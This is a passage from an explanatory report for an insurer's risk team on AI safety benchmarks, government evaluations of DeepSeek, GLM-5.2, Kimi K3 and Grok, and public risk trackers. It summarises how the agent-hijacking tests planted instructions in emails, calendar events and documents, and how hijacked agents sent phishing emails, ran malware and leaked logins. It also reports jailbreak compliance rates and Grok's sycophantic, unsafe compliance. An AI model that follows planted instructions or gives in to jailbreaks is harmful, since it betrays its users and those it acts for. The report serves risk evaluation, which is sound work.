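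Buyers will have trouble finding a rating that covers multi-agent risks in realistic conditions. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks and found that 34 ran in simplified sandboxes. These included all nine benchmarks devoted to multi-agent risks, which also gave the agents only a limited set of tools.

### How common the weaknesses are

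These problems extend beyond a few badly designed tests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers already understood, 89% used fixed data, and 68% relied on single exchanges with the model. Only 34% listed the risks they left out. The team classified the benchmarks by hand and describes the counts as indicative.

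The most important weakness for a risk manager may be how the benchmarks handle severity. In 79% of the 210 benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass/fail rate, which counts a rude reply and a dangerous medical error equally. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues show how a deployer could add the missing information, using GPT-4 Turbo and copyright as an example. Suppose a service handles 3.6 million queries a year and 1% are relevant attacks. At a benchmark failure rate of 0.6%, that gives 216 failures a year. If 0.2% of those lead to a legal claim costing $31,591 on average, the expected cost is about $13,600 a year. The estimate is very rough and probably too high, because it uses the rate of all jailbreak attempts in place of the rate for copyright alone. But the same number of failures of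 another kind could cost far more.

### Why standard benchmarks are still worth having

Each company could instead write its own tests, which can fit the job better. But these tests also need scorers, and a small insurer is unlikely to check its scorer against thousands of human labels. If every supplier used private prompts and its own definition of unsafe, buyers would have no common basis for comparing suppliers.

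Mistakes are also easier to find in public benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell could examine five of them in detail because their creators had published the prompts and scoring methods. Outsiders cannot examine a supplier's internal test this way if they see only a score, such as 98%.

Standard tests are useful for some purposes even when their scorers are imperfect. They consistently identified two models whose refusals had been removed, which is what a first screening should do. They can also track a model over time, since a fixed scorer that is too strict in March will usually still be too strict in June. The comparison becomes unreliable if a new version writes in a different style, so the tester needs to check the scorer against fresh responses.

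None of these researchers argues for giving up on benchmarks. Yu and colleagues say that benchmarks have revealed real vulnerabilities, and Desai and colleagues warn against using their findings to oppose safety testing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell want better evidence about scorers, without forcing everyone to use the same scorer.

### When to trust a ranking and what to ask for

A ranking is most useful when a model is near the top or bottom, the gap in unsafe rates is large, and the harm is concrete, such as help with fraud. The insurer can then reasonably drop a model near the bottom.

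The insurer needs a second benchmark when the candidates have similar scores, when a model is fine-tuned, or when the decision depends on privacy, hate or politics. The second benchmark should use a different kind of scorer as well as different prompts. If the two disagree, the insurer should not average the results, because the benchmarks may be measuring different things. It should find out which benchmark's definition of unsafe is closer to its own.

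To do that, it needs the test settings, which can differ even within one platform, as they do on Microsoft Foundry. A supplier or rating body should be able to provide the following:

| What to request | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The judge model and version, its instructions, any examples, the scale and the threshold | The same responses can be 12% or 97% unsafe |
| Evidence of the scorer's accuracy on current models, by type of harm | Judges can do little better than chance on attacks |
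| The answer format | It can change which model comes first |
| The scaffold, tools and guardrails | Their effects differ from model to model |
| The exact model version, test date and sampling settings | Another tester needs them to repeat the result |
| The prompts and saved responses | The buyer can score them again |

Saved responses are probably the most valuable item, because the insurer can use them to compare scorers without running the model again. Suppose it has 1,000 responses from one candidate. One scorer flags 60 of them and another flags 120, with 40 flagged by both. The published rate could be 6% or 12%, depending on the scorer. Staff read the 100 responses on which the scorers disagree and find 35 unsafe under the insurer's own policy. They also confirm the 40 that both scorers flagged, bringing the total to 75, or 7.5%.

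Both scorers might have missed some unsafe responses, so the staff also read a random 100 of the 860 that neither flagged. If two of those are unsafe, there are probably about 17 in the whole group, and the estimate rises to roughly 9%. This step is imprecise because it rests on two responses, but skipping it would mean assuming that the scorers never miss the same unsafe response. In total, the staff read 240 responses instead of 1,000, and the insurer gets a rate based on its own definition of unsafe.

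## The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

A government tester doesn't sell security products or depend on developers' fees, so the insurer might expect its findings to be the most neutral available. The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. It tests some American models before release and has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported that they were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than American ones. The government has since ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, but mostly for reasons that CAISI's security tests did not cover.

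### Three DeepSeek models and four American ones

CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, including software engineering and cyber skills.

Two of the security results matter most to a deployer. The first comes from tests of agent hijacking. In earlier work on such tests, CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack account and a bank. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task and some simulated tools, plants an attack in the data, and counts the attack as successful if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

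In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the US frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

The second result is that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI's announcement doesn't identify which of the four US models were included in the average for either result.

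R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so CAISI compared DeepSeek's best security result with the American average. But V3.1 performed best, and a company that chose it for its ability would have got a less secure model than the one behind the headline figures.

The 12-fold figure is hard to use on its own because the announcement omits the two rates behind it. Suppose attackers send the insurer's chatbot 50 emails a month with hidden instructions. If the American models follow 1% of them and DeepSeek's follows 12%, the insurer can expect one hijacking every two months with an American model and six a month with DeepSeek's. If the rates are 5% and 60%, it can expect two or three a month even with an American model, and should probably not let either read customers' email unsupervised. The jailbreak result is more useful because it includes both rates, and the 86-point gap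 between them is far too wide to be explained by a slightly strict scorer.

### Restrictions before and after the report

Some official bans preceded the evaluation. The Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, reportedly banned DeepSeek on its devices in March 2025, six months before the evaluation, according to Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade restrictions. KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters story, lists bans by the Navy and by states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia, but does not date them.

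A law passed afterwards, in December 2025, targeted the use of DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. In an order dated 24 July 2026 and made public in October, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems.

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the order in detail. DHS objects that what officials type could end up on DeepSeek's servers in China, where the state has wide powers to access private companies' systems. It adds that DeepSeek collects personal information when users open an account, and that researchers found critical vulnerabilities in its iPhone app. It also warns that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but does not say that any have been found in them.

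Bot Mutiny's list of sources from the order's footnotes includes DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and an analysis of the iPhone app by the security company NowSecure, but nothing from CAISI. That list may be incomplete, and DHS also reviewed a recommendation and evidence from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which could have drawn on CAISI's work. Still, no official decision is publicly known to cite the evaluation.

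Under the order, an agency that wants to keep DeepSeek must apply in writing, give a compelling justification and describe any alternative mitigations. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, then approves or refuses the application. Agencies have 60 days from the order's issue to apply. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, about four weeks before the public could read the order.

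CAISI's results got some use in Congress. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, who hoped the report would win more support from both parties for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. There is no sign that Congress has passed that bill, which will lapse if it is not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The same is true of the broader No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban AI models from all "foreign adversary" countries in federal IT systems. In October, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), its sponsor, John Moolenaar, was still describing what it would do "if passed". He welcomed the DHS order and cited his own committee's investigation of DeepSeek rather than CAISI's evaluation.

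### What a company removes by running the model itself

DHS was mainly worried about DeepSeek's hosted service, while CAISI's security tests were about the model. The difference matters because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters, or weights, and run the models on their own servers. CAISI tested the models this way in 2025 rather than through DeepSeek's service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

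| Risk | Source of the risk | Does running the weights yourself remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and account details reach servers in China | Hosted service | Yes |
| Security flaws in DeepSeek's phone app | Hosted service | Yes, if staff stop using the app |
| The developer changes the model without notice | Hosted service | Yes, because the company decides when to update |
| Agent hijacking | Model | No, though limits on tools and data reduce the damage |
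| Compliance with jailbroken requests | Model | No, though guardrails can block some of it |
| Slanted political answers | Model | No |
| Malicious code in the downloaded files | Model files | No, so the company has to scan them |

If the insurer ran R1-0528 on its own servers, customers' questions would not need to pass through DeepSeek's servers, but a hijacked chatbot could still email a customer's records to an attacker. The insurer would also be responsible for any filters, since the download does not include whatever protections DeepSeek places around its own service. Renting the model from an American cloud company would also keep prompts away from DeepSeek if the contract and technical set-up ruled out any transfer, but the model would have the same weaknesses.

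CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. How much this matters depends on how the model is used. It is a serious defect in a tool that summarises world news but a minor one in a chatbot that answers questions about flood insurance.

The DHS order does not separate the risk of sending data to China from the risks of the model itself. It covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which seems to include an American company's product that runs the weights on American servers. The argument about data sent to China is much weaker for such a product, and CAISI's hijacking result would have been better evidence for banning it.

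A company may also be using a DeepSeek model without knowing it. In a joint report with the Select Committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. Developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. The insurer should therefore ask its software suppliers which base model they use and who hosts it.

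### The evaluations that followed

CAISI has kept testing Chinese models, but it has not tested the same things each time:

| Published | Model | Agent hijacking | Refusals or jailbreaks | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Yes | Yes | Performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | No | No | Ability, censorship and adoption |
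| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | No | Ability and cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes | Ability, security and safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | No | In part | Cyberattack ability |

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in ability. It also found the model cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI published no safety results with these findings, so the report doesn't help a security team that wants to know whether DeepSeek has fixed its weaknesses.

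Ten days later, the research group FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), which reported that low-skill attackers got past V4 Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 94%, because the attacks and requests were different, but they give no reason to think the problem had gone away.

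CAISI returned to DeepSeek V4's security in July, when its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a V4 model as a comparison. GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models. A buyer who looked only at the report with DeepSeek's name in the title would have missed this comparison.

The GLM-5.2 report also explains the hijacking test in more detail than the 2025 announcement. The testers hid attacks in simulated emails, calendar events and documents, and set four attacker tasks. For each model, they tried 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, picked the most effective one for each task and hiding place, and measured its success on a separate set. This is closer to how a real attacker would behave, since they would also drop attacks that don't work. Using a separate set keeps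 lucky results in the first round from inflating the measured success rate.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used software that kept inventing new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones, though this part covered only one attacker task and one hiding place. So the insurer can't assume that Chinese models in general resist hijacking poorly, or that a model with a score of zero is immune. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, but some much more often than others.

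GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But 30 requests is a small sample. If a model complied with two of them, the 95% confidence interval for its compliance rate would be roughly 2% to 21%. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten agent tasks where CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models.

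CAISI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network with no defenders, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The report's only safety result is about misuse, and it does not cover whether Kimi K3 would be safe as a company's own agent.

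If a cyber rating shows that a freely available model is good at cyberattacks, a bank or insurer has reason to fix its software faster, whichever model it buys. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A bank that had banned DeepSeek from its own systems would have been just as exposed to that attack.

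The same House report relies on NIST for the claim that a Zhipu model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. That model is probably newer than GLM-5.2, which Kimi K3 had already overtaken in July. Congress has used CAISI's work to argue about national security more visibly than any agency has used it to choose a product.

### An evaluator with a national interest

CAISI has no commercial stake in DeepSeek, but it serves government policy. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in them. CAISI describes itself as a key part of NIST's efforts to advance "American leadership in AI". In the announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

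Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency, argues in a blog post that the mandate predetermined the conclusion. It still accepts that DeepSeek's models appear to have real security weaknesses, provided the methods are sound. The criticism is fair about the choice of subject, because officials told to look for risks in Chinese models will report such risks, but that doesn't mean the measurements are wrong.

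Several of CAISI's later findings were awkward for the policy. It reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than the comparable American model and that no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2. Its methods for evaluating V4 Pro also suggest that it wasn't only trying to embarrass DeepSeek. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the unflattering ones afterwards, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it had set the model up properly.

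National interest is more likely to show in how the government frames a result. In its 2025 announcement, the government said that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but its evidence was that one American model (GPT-5-mini, according to Axios) cost 35% less on average than V3.1. Outsiders also can't check everything. They can't repeat the current hijacking test because the benchmark is private, and Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the Kimi K3 comparison doesn't name the leading American models.

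In the GLM-5.2 security tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' outer safeguards switched on and the Chinese models without any added. This is a reasonable basis for a purchase because it matches what a customer would get from each, but it is a poor basis for judging which model is safer without outer safeguards. It also understates how safe a company could make an open-weight model by adding its own filters. The insurer could make a fairer comparison by running DeepSeek's model and an American open-weight one, such as gpt-oss, on its own servers with the same filters and the same planted emails.

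## Grok and the US General Services Administration

CAISI tests AI models but does not decide which ones federal agencies may buy. The General Services Administration (GSA) has its own staff test models, and it also negotiates prices and contracts for US agencies and runs USAi, a platform where government employees can try models from several companies. Between September 2025 and February 2026, GSA cleared Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, for purchase but kept it off USAi, and the Pentagon approved it for classified work. Most public knowledge of these decisions comes from leaks and unnamed officials, because GSA has not published its test results.

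### How GSA approves a model

In August 2025, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the agency's process for evaluating AI models in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech*. An AI safety team tests each model with evaluation sets covering performance and harms such as hate speech. The team then takes the results to a safety board, which considers whether the model's behaviour meets its standards. GSA approves models in "families", so one decision can cover several versions.

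The team tests a model with no system prompt, with a normal one and with a "negative" one, presumably written to bring out bad behaviour. Suppose it sends a model 500 harmful requests each way and gets 60 unsafe responses with no system prompt (12%), 10 with the normal one (2%) and 225 with the negative one (45%). If the limit is 5%, the model passes only with the normal prompt. An agency buying a finished chatbot with fixed instructions can use that result. An agency that connects the bare model to its own software, without protective instructions, should expect a rate closer to 12%. If somebody changed the instructions for the worse, the rate could rise towards 45%.

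Approving model families saves GSA from repeating the whole process for every release, but it relies on related models behaving alike. A smaller, faster version may refuse harmful requests less often than the one the team tested.

GSA gets models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and tests them on its own infrastructure, so the developer doesn't run the tests. But GSA is still a buyer, and its safety team works for the same leaders who negotiate deals with developers and answer to a White House that wants agencies to adopt AI quickly. Outsiders can't check the team's work because GSA has not published its test prompts or pass mark.

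### A dropped deal and a new one

GSA and xAI seemed close to an agreement in June 2025. Their staff met on 4 June. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* describes a contract document, marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25", on the website of Carahsoft, which resells software to the government.

In early July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. xAI temporarily took it offline, PolitiFact reported. The company apologised and blamed a code change. Someone had apparently added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "not shy away" from certain claims. Musk acknowledged that the model could be "too compliant to user prompts", according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. The two explanations are compatible, because an overly compliant model will also follow bad instructions.

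GSA then backed out of the deal, according to The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract*, which relies on reporting by Wired. A public scandal rather than a failed test seems to have stopped the deal, since GSA had not finished its evaluation. The Pentagon, by contrast, gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million within days of the scandal, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Douglas Matty, spoke of speeding up the use of AI in warfighting and intelligence, as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported.

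GSA launched USAi in August without Grok. GSA said that a model's absence was not "a final determination" and that it was treating all companies equally. Whitman said his staff were looking at Grok only from a "measurement perspective" and had not put it into operation.

Later that month Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, the Federal Acquisition Service, told his staff by email that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH [White House]". The schedule is GSA's catalogue of products that agencies can buy on agreed terms. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved for government use*, which also draws on Wired, adds that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were on sale to agencies by the end of the following week.

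On 25 September GSA announced a discount agreement with xAI. Until March 2027, an agency could get Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for a single payment of 42 cents, and xAI would supply engineers to help. Gruenbaum told the Wall Street Journal that he liked "strong competition and market tension" between models, according to Fortune (2025). Competition is a reasonable argument for giving agencies more choice, but it has no bearing on whether a particular model is safe.

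A GSA official gave the safety case for Grok in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The safety team analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4 with help from GSA's data scientists. The team tried to reproduce the July outputs, tested for systematic bias and looked for the root cause. It gave the results to the Chief Data Officer's office, which decided Grok 4 could be used within the safety team's guidelines.

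The clearance was conditional, and an agency would need to know the conditions. GSA's announcement of the deal covers the price, the models and the engineers, but contains no test results or guidelines. The official's account doesn't mention the safety board that Whitman had described, or any tests of Grok 4 Fast, which was part of the deal. GSA may have treated Grok 4 Fast as a member of the Grok 4 family.

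It is also unclear when the tests ended. Whitman spoke in early August as if the evaluation was still under way, Grok went back on sale at the end of that month, and the official described the finished tests in late September. If the tests ended only in September, agencies could have bought Grok for several weeks before GSA's own staff cleared it.

### The internal report and USAi

The next known evaluation was much less favourable. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (27 February 2026), a GSA team had sent top officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The report concluded that the failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to unusual cases.

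"Unguarded" probably means without filters or protective instructions, though the published extracts don't define it. On that reading, the report and the September clearance could both be right, because Grok, like the invented model above, could pass with a protective system prompt and fail without one. The quoted finding includes no failure rate or comparison with other models, many of which would also do worse without guardrails. However, people who had reviewed Grok for the government told the Journal that it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which manipulated or inaccurate data corrupts the data a model relies on. Wilkins, in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk's Erratic and Sycophantic Grok Being Deployed*, adds from the same reporting that GSA considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate.

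The finding was relevant to USAi. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) quotes a government statement that the platform does not "have guardrails beyond those provided by our model providers". If Grok's own protections were weak, government employees using it on USAi would have had little other protection.

Grok stayed off USAi, largely because of safety concerns, according to the Journal's sources. But GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on the site, which displayed it without offering the model, so agencies could not rely on the logo as a sign of approval.

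Gruenbaum defended GSA's handling of Grok, saying that the agency rigorously evaluates models, had followed established procedures and would "maintain our determination to keep it on schedule". He seems to have meant the purchasing schedule, which would mean that GSA had decided to keep selling Grok after the report. Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk's Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a brief summary of other outlets' reporting, says that GSA's head, Ed Forst, raised concerns with the White House, whose chief of staff then called xAI. The company replied that it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes. If this is accurate, GSA's tests may have covered a different configuration from the one xAI wanted agencies to use. Testing the government platform and publishing the result would have settled the question.

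### The Pentagon's decision

The Pentagon also had internal warnings about Grok. In November 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, reviewed several language models and found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with others, including Anthropic's Claude. The Journal's sources said this deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The review was classified, and it predated Grok 4, so it was weak evidence about the model available in 2026. More recently, the Pentagon's responsible-AI team circulated memos about Grok's safety problems. The team's chief, Matthew Johnson, left in February 2026, partly because he felt that safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter.

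That month xAI signed an agreement that allowed the military to use Grok in classified systems. Safety scores had little to do with the decision. Claude had been the only model available in those systems, and the Pentagon needed a possible replacement because Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

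Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called xAI a "national champion" and said the department was excited to work with it. Officials also had war games in mind, because they found Grok good at imitating an adversary. A model that readily plays a hostile role may fail a safety test for that reason, so a poor score doesn't rule it out for every job. But its usefulness in war games would be a poor argument for letting it advise on real targets.

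Critics saw the approval as a failure of oversight. J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued in *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* that political favouritism towards Musk could not replace independent testing and enforceable safeguards. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon had tested Grok and whether it had required xAI to address the GSA and NSA findings. She asked for answers by 30 March, but there is no sign of a public reply. The Pentagon has published no test results, though it may have run classified tests.

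### Whether a failed test bound anyone

The decisions about Grok don't necessarily contradict one another, because they covered different uses and different people made them:

| Decision | Who had authority | Known evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to agencies | GSA's purchasing arm, reportedly on White House orders | Tests of Grok 3 and 4; Grok 4 found usable within guidelines | On sale |
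| Access through USAi | GSA, but the person or board is not public | Safety concerns, including unsafe compliance without guardrails | Kept off |
| Use in classified systems | Pentagon leadership | NSA's 2024 review and internal warnings; no published test of the classified version | Agreement signed |

An agency that buys Grok can still add filters, restrict it to public documents and test the finished system before deploying it. GSA has more reason to be strict on USAi, where it provides the access itself. The Pentagon can choose its own safeguards and may accept a risk that GSA would not. Each decision could therefore be defensible, provided that somebody tested the configuration each group would use. The public record doesn't show that anyone did this for the classified version.

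The record shows that the safety team had limited authority. Its findings may have kept Grok off a platform that GSA controls, but they did not take it off sale or bind the Pentagon. GSA has published no rule on what happens when a model fails, who can override the result or whether a new failure reopens an old approval. Without such a rule, Gruenbaum could say that GSA had followed its procedures, and outsiders could not judge whether he was right.

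GSA's staff sent their superiors an unfavourable report on a model that the White House reportedly wanted on sale, which suggests they could still measure the model honestly despite political pressure. Their independence was of limited use, however, because other officials could leave the model on sale whatever the staff found.

The insurer could have the same problem if its procurement office signed a contract for the whole group before the risk team had finished its tests. To avoid this, it could treat the contract only as permission to buy and require separate approval for each use. If the model failed the tests in the chatbot's configuration, the launch would stop unless a named executive signed an exception giving the reasons, the added safeguards and an expiry date.

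### Help from CAISI and new contract terms

In 2026 GSA and CAISI agreed to work together on tests for USAi. According to GSA's announcement, CAISI will provide tools and advice to help GSA evaluate advanced models, select and interpret benchmarks, and test models in real federal workflows. They will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. These could fix some of the problems in the Grok case. If a checklist recorded the test settings, an agency could see whether a result applied to its own system.

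CAISI is outside GSA, so it adds a second group of experts who don't report to GSA's leaders, though both bodies belong to the same administration. The announcement doesn't give CAISI a veto or commit either body to publishing results, so officials could still ignore the tests even if they improve.

Separate rules, issued by the White House budget office in December 2025, rely partly on information from suppliers. Hickok, whose organisation has campaigned against the use of Grok in government, objects that these rules let suppliers evaluate themselves. The rules also call for changes to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", so the Grok agreement could remain unchanged until it expires in March 2027.

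GSA's newer contract clause is stronger as written. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause took formal effect on 19 October and lets the government run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety. The government can suspend a model at any time, and the supplier has seven days to report a material change that weakens guardrails. A similar change to Grok's instructions would probably fall under this rule, but a supplier could meet the deadline and still report the change after harmful outputs had reached users. The clause also doesn't require officials to suspend a model that fails a test, and contracting officers decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts.

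Grok's use in government has grown. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, on 31 August 2026. Some earlier reports wrongly said it had already joined. The Pentagon says that Grok has cleared Impact Level 5, so it can handle sensitive unclassified data. That clearance concerns the security of the hosting environment and doesn't show how often the model complies with harmful requests. The planned uses include market research and supply-chain management, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These uses are much less dangerous than battlefield decisions, but the platform already had 1.7 million users.

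The public also gained access to Grok on 29 September, when the government launched the chatbot America.gov. Blanco (2026), in *America.gov*, cites Joe Gebbia, the administration's chief design officer, as saying that the chatbot uses both Gemini and Grok to answer questions using nearly 29,000 official websites. It isn't clear how the site divides questions between the two models or who tested Grok for this use. Hickok's March list of USAi suppliers still did not include Grok, and there is no sign that GSA has added it since. Members of the public may therefore be getting answers from a model that GSA does not offer to government staff on USAi.

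More agencies may soon depend on GSA's judgement. GSA began charging for USAi in September, and in October its AI architecture lead, Ryan Palmer, argued that the service was worth paying for because GSA handled the "boring" work of acquisition and testing, so agencies could "just rapidly turn the key" (FedScoop, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*, 2026). An agency that does no tests of its own would be using GSA's result much like an outside rating. It would need to ask GSA for the test settings, what conditions GSA had attached, and whether any later test had changed GSA's view.

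## Public trackers: watching model risk change over time

An organisation that approved a model last year needs to know whether that model or its alternatives have since become more or less safe. Public trackers can help because they run the same tests on many models and add new models as they come out. Three of them work in quite different ways: the Risk Index from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit; the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise; and the AI Security Leaderboard from FAR.AI, the group that stress-tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

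| | Risk Index | Concordia's platform | AI Security Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Leading models, six tests | Models from 15 developers, four risk domains | Flagship models from four developers, five areas of misuse |
| Measure | Average score from 0 to 100 | An index for each domain that reflects both ability and safety | Estimated cost of defeating a model's safeguards |
| Safer result | Lower | Lower | Higher |
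| Date of results | Late 2025 | Third quarter of 2025 | July 2026 |
| Updates | No schedule announced at launch | Apparently quarterly | With each major model release |

Developers have since released newer models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, is more current and has November 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

### What an average of unlike tests hides

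The Risk Index has the simplest formula of the three. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, it is the average of a model's scores on six tests of risky behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest model at launch, with a score of 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro led the Center's rankings for ability but came ninth for safety.

Two invented models show how much the average can conceal:

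| What the test measures | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Answering risky biology questions | 10 | 50 |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 60 | 20 |
| Overconfidence on difficult academic questions | 30 | 60 |
| Giving false answers under pressure | 50 | 20 |
| Strategic deception in text-based scenarios | 30 | 40 |
| Harmful actions in text adventure games | 24 | 14 |
| Average | 34 | 34 |

The insurer should prefer Q, because its customers are far more likely to put pressure on a chatbot than to ask it about viruses. A company that sells laboratory software might choose P. Neither company can use the average of 34 as a probability in a risk calculation, because it is not the chance of any particular event.

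Equal weights don't give the tests equal influence either. If overconfidence scores ranged from 20 to 80 across models and jailbreak scores only from 30 to 40, differences in overconfidence could move the average by ten points, and differences in jailbreak scores by less than two. The ranking would then mostly reflect overconfidence.

That test also depends partly on ability, because it compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. If a model states 90% confidence and is right 20% of the time, and its successor states the same confidence but is right 50% of the time, the gap shrinks from 70 points to 40. If the test scored that gap directly, the six-test average would fall by five points even though the model's stated confidence hadn't changed.

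### When ability and refusals both rise

Concordia's platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It gives models a capability score and a safety score in each domain, and its index reflects both. A simplified version of such an index would be:

risk = dangerous ability × share of harmful requests the model does not refuse

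Suppose a model scores 50 for dangerous ability and refuses 60% of harmful requests, which gives a risk of 20. Its successor scores 80 and refuses 70%, which gives 24. The successor refuses more often, but its risk is a fifth higher because it gives an attacker more useful help with the harmful requests it does answer.

For its chatbot, the insurer should look mainly at the safety scores, because learning more virology doesn't make the model more dangerous to policyholders. The capability scores are more relevant to the team that defends the insurer's network, since criminals can use the same models.

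Concordia describes itself as independent, but it has worked with at least one developer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists staff from Concordia and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, as its contributors. A buyer comparing Chinese models should know about this collaboration, though it doesn't show that the platform's scores are biased.

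### What an attack costs

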